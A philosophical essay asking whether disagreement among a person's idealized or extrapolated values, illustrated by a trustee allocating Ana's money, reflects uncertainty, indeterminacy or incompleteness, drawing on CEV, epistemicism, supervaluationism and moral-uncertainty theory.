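# When a Person's Idealized Values Disagree: Uncertainty or Indeterminacy

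## Extrapolated values and why they disagree

A person's extrapolated values are what she would want if she knew more, thought longer, or were free of faults she regrets. In moral philosophy, this idea is central to *full-information accounts* of a person's good. On these accounts, what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in intellect and in imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go (Norlin 1995). This better-informed self is her "Ideal Advisor".

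In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, which Norlin reviews, Rosati (1995) criticizes full information accounts of a person's good. She begins with choices between paths that seem incommensurable, such as a life in the arts and a life in business. Each path would make someone a different person, and Rosati asks how anyone could compare what she would love and hate as each of them. Idealized advisors raise a similar difficulty, because two careful ways of improving one person's standpoint can produce advisors who want different things for her, and it is unclear what their disagreement means.

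### Fred and the diamond

In the simplest case, a person's extrapolated values do not disagree. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an essay on what a vastly powerful AI should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Fred choosing between two boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred nevertheless wants box B.

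Yudkowsky gives four reasons for thinking that giving Fred box A does not help him. First, Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and would have been happier with B. Second, anyone could predict that he would look back on A with regret and on B with satisfaction. Third, he wanted "the box containing the diamond", and A was only his guess at which box that was. Fourth, he would have chosen B if he had known which box held the diamond. All four reasons apply in this story, but in other cases only some of them might. Someone might live happily with a choice she would never have made had she known the facts, because she never finds out what she missed.

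Only the last reason gives a general method, which is to change something about the person's standpoint and see what she then chooses. With the boxes, the change is so small that people skip over it and say "Fred wants box B". Yudkowsky then gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Besides more facts, Fred needs new skills, years of education, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky adds that if chance quantum events sent Fred's life down different branches, the Freds at the ends of those branches, all better informed than he is now, would probably write different AIs.

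The essay's proposal concerns humankind rather than Fred. Under *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused preference of 60%. Where the extrapolation diverges, Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later wiki article on the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, might want not to be turned into paperclips but might never agree on the best pizza topping. The AI should then prevent people from being turned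 into paperclips without interfering in their choice of topping.

Most discussion of CEV has been about disagreement between people. But CEV takes each person's extrapolated volition as an input, and a single person's extrapolated volition may also contain disagreement.

### What an idealization does

An *idealization* is a specified way of improving a person's standpoint and working out what she would then want. Arbital lists three directions of improvement. The first is knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator has only lemonade, you bring lemonade because that is what he would want if he knew. The second is argument. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is reflectivity, meaning better self-knowledge and, to some degree, better self-control. A man who believes he campaigns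 against green shoes out of the goodness of his heart might change his mind if he saw a printout of his emotions and found mostly bitterness towards the people who wear them. Self-control also raises the question, according to Arbital, of which parts of a self get to control which others.

An idealization produces a set of extrapolated values, often as a *utility function*. A utility function assigns a number to each option, so that the person prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. When outcomes depend on chance, the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. If three options have the values 10, 4 and 0, an even gamble between the best and the worst is worth 5 on average, so the person prefers it to getting the middle option for certain. If the middle option had the value 6, the order of the three options would be the same, but the person would prefer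 the middle option to the gamble.

A person's actual preferences may not fit any utility function. Arbital describes someone who, offered slices of pizza in pairs, picks onions over pineapple, pineapple over mushrooms, and mushrooms over onions. A utility function that matched these choices would have to rank onions above onions, which is impossible. An idealization has to remove the circularity, and it could do so in several ways. It could choose the slice she picks when offered all three, the slice she would enjoy most intensely, or the slice she would ask for after someone explained her circular preferences to her. Arbital says this last answer might vary wildly with the wording of the explanation.

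Some changes to a person plainly do not improve her standpoint. Yudkowsky points out that one could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of its leaves. Fred would rightly object. An idealization is *admissible* if nobody has ruled it out as a distortion of the person's values. Replacing Fred with a plant is inadmissible, as hypnosis or a blow to the head would be.

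A less obvious case shows what can support a change in someone's values. Fred decides to murder Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the reason he gives is a rationalization. But he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it, a hope that would deepen over the years. With less hatred, he would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky counts that later judgment as Fred's volition. Fred's existing wish to outgrow his hatred supports reducing it. A change that weakened his conscience and left his hatred intact would have no such support.

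CEV includes a clause saying that the extrapolation should proceed as we wish it to proceed, but Yudkowsky thinks a person's wishes cannot settle everything about the process. One cannot define wisdom as whatever a person would call wisdom if she were wiser, because that definition is circular. One can start with something easier to specify, such as giving her more facts and faster thought, then ask that self what wisdom is, move her in that direction, and ask again. Somebody still has to choose the starting point and the order of the steps. Yudkowsky grants that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different end points, each stable by its own standards, or might all lead to much the same place, and he does not claim to know which.

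### Spread, muddle and distance

To describe how an extrapolation can go wrong or stay open, Yudkowsky introduces three quantities, which he calls ad hoc.

*Spread* occurs where a person's extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, intractable or random. For example, there is spread if you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, but not if you will predictably want one or predictably not want one.

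*Muddle* is inconsistency or self-contradiction. For example, your volition is muddled if you would not want a banana after getting one but would complain indignantly if you didn't get one.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to your present self, and how firm the steps towards it were. The scale starts at your actual decision, called "ground zero". At a short distance, you would readily agree once the volition was explained. At a medium distance, you would need a good deal of education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, your present self would find it incomprehensible.

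Further idealization can reduce or increase the spread. Yudkowsky's example is a person who cannot decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City. If a nicer version of her would predictably move to Australia, taking into account her wish to be a better person removes the spread. But if she is unsure what kind of person she wants to become, that uncertainty can affect hundreds or millions of other decisions, and taking her wish into account will increase the spread.

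The definition of spread covers different kinds of unpredictability. Yudkowsky says that the 30% may depend on variables that are "deterministic but unknown", computationally intractable, or quantum-random. If your wanting a banana depends on whether there is one in the kitchen, somebody could find out by looking. If it depends on the exact course of your thoughts overnight, and the starting conditions fix this course but no computer could work it out by morning, the only obstacle is the time needed to calculate. If it depends on a quantum event that has not happened yet, then on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics nothing in the present state of the world fixes the result, so neither looking nor calculating would help. The figure is 30% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

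Parts of the essay support each view. Answering a question about method, Yudkowsky says the aim is to pose the problem so that approximating the answer is "a question of simple fact", which ordinary reasoning about evidence can handle. Answering another about how detailed the extrapolation must be, he says the AI should extrapolate a range of possibilities, because with quantum uncertainty "no definite answer may exist even in principle". The two remarks are compatible if the simple fact is about the range of possibilities.

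### Ana's money

An extrapolation can also remain unsettled because two procedures both qualify as idealization but give different answers. This can happen without any hidden fact, long calculation or randomness.

Suppose a trustee must allocate some of Ana's money as she would want if she knew more and had thought longer. The trustee can give it to a nature reserve, give it to a music school, split it between the two, or give nothing. Ana cares about the wild land near her town and the children who grow up in the town, and she has never had to weigh one against the other.

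In Idealization 1, Ana learns the facts first and then reflects. She finds out which species live on the land, what will become of it without the money, how many pupils the school could take and how they tend to fare. The loss of the land is irreversible, this takes hold of her early, and she builds her later reflection around it. In Idealization 2, she reflects with friends first and then learns the facts. Several of the friends owe a good deal to a music teacher, and in their company she comes to think of giving as a way to open up a child's life. When she then learns the same facts about the reserve and the school, the ones about the pupils strike her as the ones that matter. These are the resulting values:

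| Option | Idealization 1: facts, then reflection | Idealization 2: friends, then facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 10 | 0 |
| School | 0 | 10 |
| Split | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |

In the table, a point in one column counts as much as a point in the other. This is a simplifying assumption, because two idealized rankings may not share a unit.

Both columns rank Split second, above Nothing. Because Split is best in neither column, rules for choosing under such conditions differ on whether the trustee may pick it. The columns have opposite favourites, Reserve and School, and each ranks the other's favourite below Nothing.

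None of Yudkowsky's three sources of spread applies here. Both Anas have the same facts, and the example stipulates that both idealizations ran to completion without any chance events. There is no muddle either, because each column is a consistent ranking. Suppose also that the two results are equally distant, so that today's Ana would find either one equally easy to follow if somebody explained it, and that nobody has found grounds for ruling out either order as a distortion of her values. Then both idealizations are admissible. In the sense that fits her case, *spread* is disagreement among the admissible idealizations of one person's values about some choice.

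If humanity's wishes fail to cohere, Yudkowsky's fallback is to try extrapolating to a different distance, then try one other order of evaluation, and give up if that fails too. This would not help Ana's trustee, because the fallback is a way to find a procedure with a coherent output, and in Ana's case both procedures already have one.

### Three readings of the disagreement

So what would Ana have wanted? There are three main ways to understand the question.

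- On the *uncertainty reading*, one of the two extrapolations is correct, and the spread reflects our ignorance of which.
- On the *indeterminacy reading*, nothing settles which extrapolation is correct, a thought that philosophers often develop through supervaluationism, the theory that counts a claim as true only if it comes out true on every admissible way of settling what is unsettled.
- On the *gap reading*, Ana's idealized ranking is settled but incomplete, so that Reserve is determinately neither better than School, nor worse, nor equally good.

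The trustee has practical reasons to care whether one extrapolation is correct. If one is, old letters, past gifts, or Ana's own opinion of those friends might be evidence of which order of reflection is truly hers, and he can ask how probable each answer is. He could also fund the school in good faith and be wrong about what she would have wanted. If nothing settles the matter, no letter could reveal the answer, and it is unclear what a probability of one half for "Ana would have wanted the reserve" would be a probability of. He could still say that she would have preferred Split to Nothing, because that is true on either extrapolation. And if her ranking has a gap in it, he may know everything about what Ana would have wanted and still have to decide where the money goes.

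## The view that there is one right answer we do not know

If one of Ana's two extrapolations is correct, her trustee has the familiar problem of having to act without knowing which one. The philosopher Robert Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), borrows an example of this kind of problem from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. At a party you told Mary that you would vote for her as party president, but you can't remember whether you promised. You have since learned that her rival has much better policies. There is a fact about whether you promised, and you have to allow for the chance that you did. Williams then changes the case so that you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were only borderline sober enough to make a binding promise. Remembering more about the evening would not tell you whether you had promised.

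On the uncertainty reading, Ana's case is like the forgotten promise. Some philosophers hold that even the borderline promise is like the forgotten one, because you either promised or you didn't, and you don't know which.

### Missing facts and unfinished calculations

Much of the spread among answers in any real extrapolation would come from ignorance. Yudkowsky supposes that an AI might work from a complete readout of a person's brain, or only from an approximate model of her mind. With the approximate model, several answers to "What would she want?" may fit everything the AI knows, and a better model would rule some of them out. Ana's trustee has far less information. He may not know that she spent her childhood summers on the land, and reading a box of old letters could take him from an even guess to near certainty.

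He is ignorant in much the same way if nobody has had time to compute the extrapolation. He would be like someone betting on a digit of pi that no computer has reached, because the digit is already fixed and he can lose the bet.

The description of Ana's case excludes both kinds of ignorance, since both idealizations were complete and used the same facts. But an idealization is admissible as long as nobody has ruled it out as a distortion, and a distortion can go unnoticed. The friends who owed so much to a music teacher may have pressed Ana harder than she realized, or the threat to the land may have taken up more of her attention than it deserved because she learned of it first. The order in which she learned things is not a fact about the land or the children. When someone reaches a different conclusion by taking the same considerations in a different order, we usually suspect a mistake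 in at least one of the two lines of reasoning.

### Smith's convergence claim

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) contains a general theory that would justify this suspicion. Smith holds that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do in her situation if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly. Part of deliberating correctly is adding and dropping desires to make the whole set more coherent and unified, much as a scientist revises a body of beliefs. Smith claims that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation.

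Smith bases part of his argument on what we mean by a reason. When two people argue about whether there is a reason to keep a promise, they think they are disagreeing about the same thing. If reasons depended on the desires each person happened to start with, both could be right and they would have nothing to argue about. He also notes that moral argument has settled disputes that once looked permanent, such as the one over slavery.

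Ana's two idealized selves disagree, even though they start from the same character. If Smith is right that all fully rational people would agree, at least one of the two falls short of full rationality, and the trustee can look for the error. Smith allows for differences in taste by counting a person's preferences as part of her situation, so a wine lover and a beer lover may have reason to go to different bars. But Ana's idealized selves are both advising the same Ana, with the same tastes, so differences in taste can't explain their disagreement.

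The argument from meaning shows at most that people who argue about reasons presuppose convergence, and that presupposition could be false. Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there would be no reasons in his sense. Whether they would converge is partly an empirical question about how people reflect. Defining "correct deliberation" as whatever leads to agreement would guarantee convergence, but it would not help the trustee tell which of the two Anas deliberated correctly. If correct deliberation requires only full information and coherence, both Anas seem to have met the standard already.

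### Epistemicism

*Epistemicism* supports the uncertainty reading without any claim about convergence. Epistemicists think that vague words such as "bald", "tall" and "heap" have exact cutoffs, even though they seem not to, and that in borderline cases we cannot know on which side of the cutoff something falls. The best-known defence is Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994).

Williamson has to explain why nobody can find the cutoffs. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, quotes his explanation for "bald". Suppose the word applies to people with fewer than 3,832 hairs on their scalps, and someone believes exactly that. What "bald" refers to depends on how a whole community uses it. If usage had been very slightly different, the cutoff would have been 3,831, and she could easily have formed a false belief in the same words and on the same grounds. Williamson holds that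 a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false in this way, so she does not know the cutoff even though her belief is true.

Epistemicism implies a hidden cutoff for baldness, which strikes many people as absurd. MacFarlane (2019) rejects the theory but concedes, in *How to Resist Epistemicism*, that its rivals also have unknowable boundaries. For example, someone who puts a third category between "tall" and "not tall" has two boundaries to place instead of one. Epistemicism also preserves ordinary logic, since every man is bald or not bald and every sentence calling him bald or not bald is true or false.

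The phrase "what Ana would want if she knew more and thought longer" is vague. It doesn't specify how much longer she must think, in whose company, or at what point thinking a thing over with friends becomes being talked into it. Epistemicists hold that the phrase nevertheless picks out one procedure with one result, and that "Ana would have wanted the reserve" is either true or false. The trustee is like someone who has forgotten whether he made a promise, except that nothing will ever remind him. He may still learn about Ana from the letters, but he can't learn from them exactly where the phrase's boundaries lie.

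Williams points out that this view is attractive because, if not knowing a borderline matter is ordinary uncertainty, there is no separate problem of how to act on it. Whatever we say about unreliable testimony or poor memory will also apply here. He also notes that the view is odd, because people who are uncertain about something can wonder about it, look for evidence, and hope that it turns out one way, and all of this seems out of place for someone who takes a matter to be borderline. The epistemicist replies that it seems out of place only because we have the wrong theory of borderline cases.

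Williams mentions another objection, from Cristian Constantinescu and Tom Dougherty. They hold that if something is a reason for a person to act, she could come to know that it is by reasoning ideally. A moral truth that nobody could know conflicts with this. The conflict seems especially serious for extrapolated values, since idealizing Ana was meant to put her in a position to know what is good for her. Each improved Ana knows what she herself wants, but on the epistemicist account neither can know whether her wants determine what is good for Ana.

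### Averaging over the possibilities

If there is a right answer, the trustee can ask how probable each candidate is and weigh the options accordingly. Suppose he gives probability *p*₁ to Idealization 1 being correct and *p*₂ to Idealization 2, and these add up to 1. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the values that each idealization assigns. The *expected value* of an option is then

EV(option) = *p*₁ × *V*₁(option) + *p*₂ × *V*₂(option),

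and the rule is to choose an option whose expected value is highest. With more than two candidates, the sum has more terms.

| Option | Idealization 1 | Idealization 2 | Expected value at 0.5 and 0.5 | Expected value at 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| School | 0 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Split | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By this rule, the trustee may fund either the reserve or the school at even odds. Any small bonus to one option would break the tie, which critics of the rule think is wrong. If a letter raises his probability for Idealization 1 to 0.6, he should fund the reserve. He should not split the money at any probability, even if splitting may feel cautious, because the better of Reserve and School always has an expected value of at least 5 and Split is worth 4. If Split were worth 6 on both idealizations, it would be the best option whenever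 the probability of Idealization 1 lay between 0.4 and 0.6.

The literature on moral uncertainty comes closest to a worked-out defence of this rule. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. They model her uncertainty as credences, or degrees of belief, in various moral theories. Each theory assigns each option a *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Their default rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, the average across theories weighted by her credences. They argue that a good rule should take account of how much information the theories supply, and they depart from the default where a theory supplies too little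 for an average to make sense.

Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, uses a case of factual uncertainty to explain why we might average across theories instead of acting on the one we find most likely. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million dollars now would pay for a device to deflect it, we should spend the money, even though we would almost certainly be wasting it. When the stakes are this unequal, the most likely outcome is a poor guide to what to do. Sepielli thinks the same may hold for moral claims. Someone who thinks it fairly unlikely that eating animals is seriously wrong may still have good reason to avoid eating them.

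The rule needs probabilities, but claims of this kind may not have them. A basic moral truth holds necessarily if it holds at all, so its probability would seem to be 1 or 0. One can answer that the probabilities are just degrees of confidence, but Sepielli finds this insufficient because it would excuse a Nazi who was very sure of his creed. He prefers probabilities that a speaker expresses by saying "probably", which can be mistaken regardless of the speaker's confidence. The trustee's 0.6 would need to be of this sort. It should rest on evidence such as Ana's letters or past gifts, and another person could tell him that he had misjudged that evidence.

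The rule also needs a common scale. The numbers a moral theory assigns to options often represent only the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so doubling all the numbers changes nothing the theory implies. If we double the second column of Ana's table, School is worth 20 on Idealization 2 and Split is worth 8. At even odds, the expected values become 5 for Reserve, 10 for School and 6 for Split. The trustee should now fund the school, although neither idealized Ana has changed her mind. Adding a constant to one column would not affect the choice, because it would change every option's expected value by the same amount.

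Ted Lockhart's solution, which Sepielli discusses, treats the best options in a situation as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. Ana's columns already meet this condition, since both run from 0 to 10. Sepielli objects that this imposes a comparison on the theories instead of finding out how they really compare. He once proposed using comparisons that the theories share. For instance, both idealized Anas prefer Split to Nothing, so one could treat the gap between those options as the same size for both. But he now accepts Toby Ord and Brian Hedden's objection that two theories can agree about the order of some options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, even if every gap is larger on one theory than on the other. One person's idealizations may be easier to compare than rival moral theories, because they all grew out of that person's present concerns. Still,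 the reflection that made the reserve matter more to Ana may have changed how much everything else matters to her too.

### Moral Twin Earth

Williamson's explanation of our ignorance depends on words whose reference changes when their usage changes. Williams argues that the reference of basic moral words does not change in this way. His evidence is Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's *Moral Twin Earth* thought experiment. Suppose that on Earth, people's use of "permissible" tracks some property to do with the consequences of actions. On Twin Earth, a planet otherwise much like ours, it tracks whether an action accords with Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids acting on principles that one could not will everyone to follow. People on both planets use the word to guide their actions and to praise and blame each other. If a visitor from Earth heard the Twin Earthers call an act permissible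 and disagreed, she would think that they were wrong about the act. She would not conclude that their word meant something else, as she would if they used "bank" for a kind of bird.

If that is the right reaction, "permissible" keeps its reference even when usage changes drastically. A shift in usage could not then easily have made a belief about the exact boundary of the permissible false, so Williamson's explanation of why nobody knows the boundary fails.

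The epistemicist can reply that a word's meaning may be able to shift slightly but not greatly. Williams compares this to a stone lying loosely in a hollow, which can move by millimetres but not by miles. He doubts that this helps, because the thought experiment seems just as convincing if the two planets differ only over borderline cases.

Schoenfield has a related objection. She imagines a couple agonizing over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". They spend the night analysing the data, work out that the word covers their case, and are relieved. Schoenfield finds it absurd that survey data could settle such a question, and thinks Williamson's theory implies that in principle they could. Williamson, however, denies that anyone could do the analysis. He says that meaning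 depends on use, but that there is no algorithm for working out meaning from use. Domosławski (2022) defends Williamson's account of reference for moral words too. Wen rejects epistemicism but argues that a modest moral realist can allow the reference of moral words to shift.

Neither objection clearly applies to Ana's case. Schoenfield considers what follows if moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, independently of how anyone thinks of them, but what Ana would want depends a great deal on Ana. "Would want if she thought longer" is not clearly a moral phrase, and small changes in what people call thinking might move its boundaries. Still, the trustee wants to do right by Ana, and if he is really asking what is good for her, his question contains the sort of word that Williams thinks is stable under such changes. It would also be strange for him to give her money to the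 music school because of how strangers use the word "reflection".

A defender of the uncertainty reading could also drop Williamson's explanation of our ignorance and still hold that we are ignorant. People fail to know plenty of things for reasons that have nothing to do with usage, and "permissible" might refer stably to a property whose exact extent is too fine for us to make out. But this leaves unexplained why borderline cases in particular are unknowable. Williams sees more promise in a theory that Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron apply to the future. They think the world itself has not settled whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains, yet ordinary uncertainty is still the right attitude to have. Williams has reservations about the details, but if the theory worked for Ana, the trustee could keep his probabilities. He could also still say that one of the two extrapolations is correct,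 though he would have to add that the world has not settled which.

### Factual or normative ignorance

Williams also asks whether the trustee's uncertainty, if it is ordinary, is factual or normative. *Factual uncertainty* is about what will happen, such as whether pressing a button will produce good food or give everyone a headache. *Normative uncertainty* is about what things are worth. For example, you may know exactly what life in a perfect virtual-reality simulation would be like, but not whether it would be a good life when the friends in it are not real people.

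The difference matters if one should average over factual uncertainty but not over normative uncertainty, which is Williams's own view. His example is an outcome that is worth 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it does not, when it is a borderline case whether the condition holds. Suppose that epistemicism is true and that you are evenly divided about whether it holds. If your uncertainty is factual, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5. If it is normative, the expected value is either 1 or 0, and you don't know which. Suppose you could instead choose an action with an expected value of 0.8. In the factual case, you know that you should choose that action. In the normative case, you are in no position to know what you ought to do, because the first outcome is better than the alternative if it is worth 1 and worse if it is worth 0.

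Williams gives reasons for treating the uncertainty that vagueness produces as normative and reasons for treating it as factual, and both apply to Ana's case. The trustee can know everything about both idealizations and still not know which of them the words "what Ana would want" pick out. This seems to be ignorance of the correct standard of value, which is normative. But he does know what principle to follow, which is to do what Ana would want if she knew more and had thought longer. He is only unsure how it applies to her, which seems factual. Williams leans towards the factual answer but says he knows of no compelling argument either way.

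Suppose Split were worth 8 on both idealizations. If the trustee's uncertainty is factual and evenly divided, he should split the money, since Reserve and School are each worth 5 in expectation. If it is normative and he may not average over it, the right choice is whichever of Reserve and School is worth 10. He cannot know which one that is, but he can be certain that splitting is wrong, even though both idealized Anas would rate it 8 out of 10. By Williams's own account, we ask what a person ought to do given her ignorance in order to get advice she can act on, and on the normative model the trustee gets none.

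MacAskill and colleagues, like Sepielli, would avoid this result by averaging in both cases. They differ from Williams partly over which question to ask. Williams compares normative uncertainty to moral ignorance, which he thinks does not excuse wrongdoing, so he sets the uncertainty aside when working out what an agent ought to do. He grants that it is a separate question what an agent is rationally required to do when she wants to act morally but is unsure what morality demands. The trustee's question is closer to that one, because he wants to do right by Ana but does not know which version of her to listen to.

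## The view that nothing settles which extrapolation is right

On the indeterminacy reading, nothing settles which version of Ana is the right one to listen to, so there is no answer for the trustee to be ignorant of. He can still say a good deal about what she would have wanted by using *supervaluationism*, a method for working out what is true when some questions have no settled answer.

### Sharpenings

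Bas van Fraassen devised the method in 1966 for sentences with names that refer to nothing, and Kit Fine applied it to vague words in 1975. Williams (2013) sets it out in *Decision making under indeterminacy* without taking a position on whether the unsettledness lies in our language or in the world.

Suppose five colour patches run from clearly red (patch 1) to clearly orange (patch 5), and the three in between are borderline. There are 32 ways of calling each patch either red or not red, but only eight correctly call patch 1 red and patch 5 not red. If we also rule out any that call a patch red but a redder patch not red, four remain, and they draw the line after patch 1, 2, 3 or 4. Each of the four is a *sharpening*, a complete way of settling the borderline cases. Epistemicists and supervaluationists agree that these are the serious candidates, but epistemicists think exactly one is correct,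 while supervaluationists think no fact makes any one of them the correct one.

A claim is *determinately true* if it is true on every sharpening, *determinately false* if it is false on every sharpening, and *indeterminate* if it is true on some and false on others. "Patch 3 is red" is indeterminate because it is true if the line falls after patch 3 or 4 and false if it falls earlier. "Patch 3 is red or it isn't" is determinately true because it is true wherever the line falls. Each sharpening makes every claim either true or false in the ordinary way, so classical logic holds on all of them, and any claim of the form "A or not A" is determinately true even if neither A nor its denial is.

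Borderline claims can also have determinate links to each other. It is indeterminate whether patch 2 is red and whether patch 3 is, but it is determinately true that if patch 3 is red, so is patch 2. So "Patch 3 is red and patch 2 isn't" is determinately false, although each half is indeterminate. "Patch 3 is red and patch 4 isn't" also has two indeterminate halves, but it is indeterminate as a whole, because it is true if the line falls after patch 3 and false if it falls elsewhere. Someone who gave every borderline claim a third value, "neither", and worked out the values of compound claims from the values of their parts would have to give both of these claims the same value.

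Oddly, the method makes it determinately true that there is a last red patch, since there is one on every sharpening, even though no particular patch is determinately the last one.

### What is determinately true of Ana

In Ana's case, each admissible idealization gives one sharpening of "what Ana would want". Each sharpening uses one whole column of the original table, so none combines the 10 for Reserve from one column with the 10 for School from the other.

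| Claim about what Ana would want | Idealization 1 | Idealization 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would prefer Split to Nothing | True | True | Determinately true |
| She would prefer Reserve to School | True | False | Indeterminate |
| Either Reserve or School would be her first choice | True | True | Determinately true |
| Split would be her first choice | False | False | Determinately false |
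| She would prefer Nothing to one of Reserve and School | True | True | Determinately true |
| If she would prefer Reserve to School, she would prefer Reserve to Split | True | True | Determinately true |

So the trustee knows before he acts that one of the two large gifts is her first choice and that she would like the other less than leaving the money alone, but nothing settles which is which. Anyone who cannot believe this has a reason to prefer the gap reading, on which neither gift is better than the other.

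Williams also describes a measure of how close an indeterminate claim comes to being determinately true. This is its *degree of truth*, the share of sharpenings on which it is true. "Patch 2 is red" has a degree of three quarters, and "patch 4 is red" one quarter. These degrees behave like probabilities. "Ana would choose Reserve first" and "Ana would choose School first" each have a degree of one half, and since they can't both be true, the degree of "she would choose one or the other first" is their sum, 1.

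This one half comes from counting idealizations, so it is different from the probability that the trustee used when he thought one answer was correct. It also changes with how finely we divide the idealizations. Suppose reflecting with friends could mean either a long weekend or a year of dinners, and Ana would favour the school either way. If we count these as separate idealizations, School's degree rises to two thirds, although nobody has learned anything about Ana. If there are infinitely many sharpenings, we also have to decide how much weight to give each range of them. The degree therefore doesn't settle what the trustee should believe about a claim that he knows to be indeterminate.

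### Whether one sharpening is correct

Supervaluationists disagree about whether truth is the same as determinate truth. On one version, a sentence is true exactly when it is true on every sharpening. "Ana would prefer the reserve to the school" is then neither true nor false, but "Ana would prefer one or the other" is true, although neither of the claims it joins is. This version breaks the ordinary rule that "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white. On the sharpening that follows Idealization 1, Ana would prefer the reserve, but the sentence "Ana would prefer the reserve" is not true, because it is false on the other sharpening.

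On the *classical* version, every claim is either true or false and exactly one sharpening is correct, but it is indeterminate which one. The general position behind this version combines classical logic and semantics with an indeterminacy that isn't ignorance. Williams reports that this position was a fringe view until about a decade before he wrote, and he thinks his own account fits naturally with it.

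This version can sound like the uncertainty reading, because its defenders also say that one of Ana's extrapolations is correct. They can say this because exactly one extrapolation is correct on each sharpening. But Idealization 1 is correct on one sharpening and Idealization 2 on the other, so neither is determinately correct. Someone who knew every determinate truth would still not know which one is correct, which is the fact the epistemicist thinks is hidden. Williamson argues that a view with this account of truth is not a version of supervaluationism. Williams regards supervaluationism as a family of views and thinks the best way to tell them apart is by how they bear on belief, desire and decision. If he is right, a trustee who says "one of them is correct" could accept either reading. To tell which, we would also have to ask whether he hopes to find out which one is correct and whether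 he thinks he could be making a mistake.

### Vague instructions

Supervaluationism describes what follows if Ana's values are unsettled, but it gives no reason to think that they are. The simplest reason is that "knew more" and "thought longer" are vague, which the epistemicist grants. "The people we wished we were" is even less definite, because someone can wish to be more patient and also wish to be less willing to put up with things.

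In *Dealing with Moral Multiplicity* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik asks which experiences an idealization may include. Every experience changes a person's brain. Reading moral philosophy is presumably legitimate and brain damage is not, but he also asks about psychedelic mushrooms, poignant music and sweeping sermons. The same question applies to Ana's evenings with friends who love their music teacher. Calling those evenings a distortion would settle her case, but it would be hard to do so without also ruling out most of the ways people come to care about things.

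The word "she" may be vague as well. Williams quotes Peter van Inwagen, who points out that a person survives a pinprick but doesn't survive being blown to bits, even if God puts the bits back together. He adds that somewhere in between there are probably disruptions that she neither definitely survives nor definitely fails to survive. Enough new knowledge and feeling might amount to such a disruption. A being who had absorbed every fact relevant to Ana's choice might be so unlike her that it is borderline whether its wants are hers.

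Someone could remove the vagueness by stipulating that "what Ana would want" means what she would want after learning the facts and then reflecting alone for a year. Williams points out that if Harry is a borderline case of baldness, we could change the meaning of "bald" so that "Harry is bald" came out clearly true, but that wouldn't change how much hair he has. Similarly, the stipulation would give the trustee a precise question with an answer, but it would be no clearer than before whether that question is the one that matters for doing right by Ana, which is what he wanted.

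Vagueness is also harmless when every reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same answer. None of them would have Ana burn the money, just as nobody needs an exact cutoff to know that a man with no hair is bald. Anyone who claims that the vagueness matters has to show that different ways of filling in the instructions give different answers.

### Order

The order of experiences might matter. Ana's two idealizations differ mainly in order, and Tomasik thinks such differences would persist in any realistic idealization. People often give extra weight to what they encounter first or last. Trying every order would be a huge task, since even ten pieces of evidence have more than 3.6 million orders, and he thinks the results would almost inevitably differ. He compares a mind to a hill covered in fresh snow, where after a few runs a sled tends to fall back into the tracks it has already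 made. Someone who idealized herself by studying philosophy might settle into one stable outlook, but she might have settled into another if she had studied biology or international relations.

Tomasik's model of moral reasoning explains how a person's values could develop in different ways without any lapse of logic. Ideas in the model are linked, and each has a positive or negative charge. An idea's score is the sum of its neighbours' charges, each multiplied by the strength of the link. If murder has a charge of −10 and someone links abortion to murder with a strength of 2, that link contributes −20 to her score for abortion. In Tomasik's example, a nature lover who scores rainforest conservation at +10 learns how much animals suffer in the wild, and her score no longer matches its neighbours. She restores the balance by deciding that unintentional suffering isn't bad, giving less weight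 to nature's unfairness, and finding some virtues in parasites. She could instead have lowered her score for conservation. Either change would make her consistent, and which one she makes may depend on how firmly she held each attitude when she learned about the suffering.

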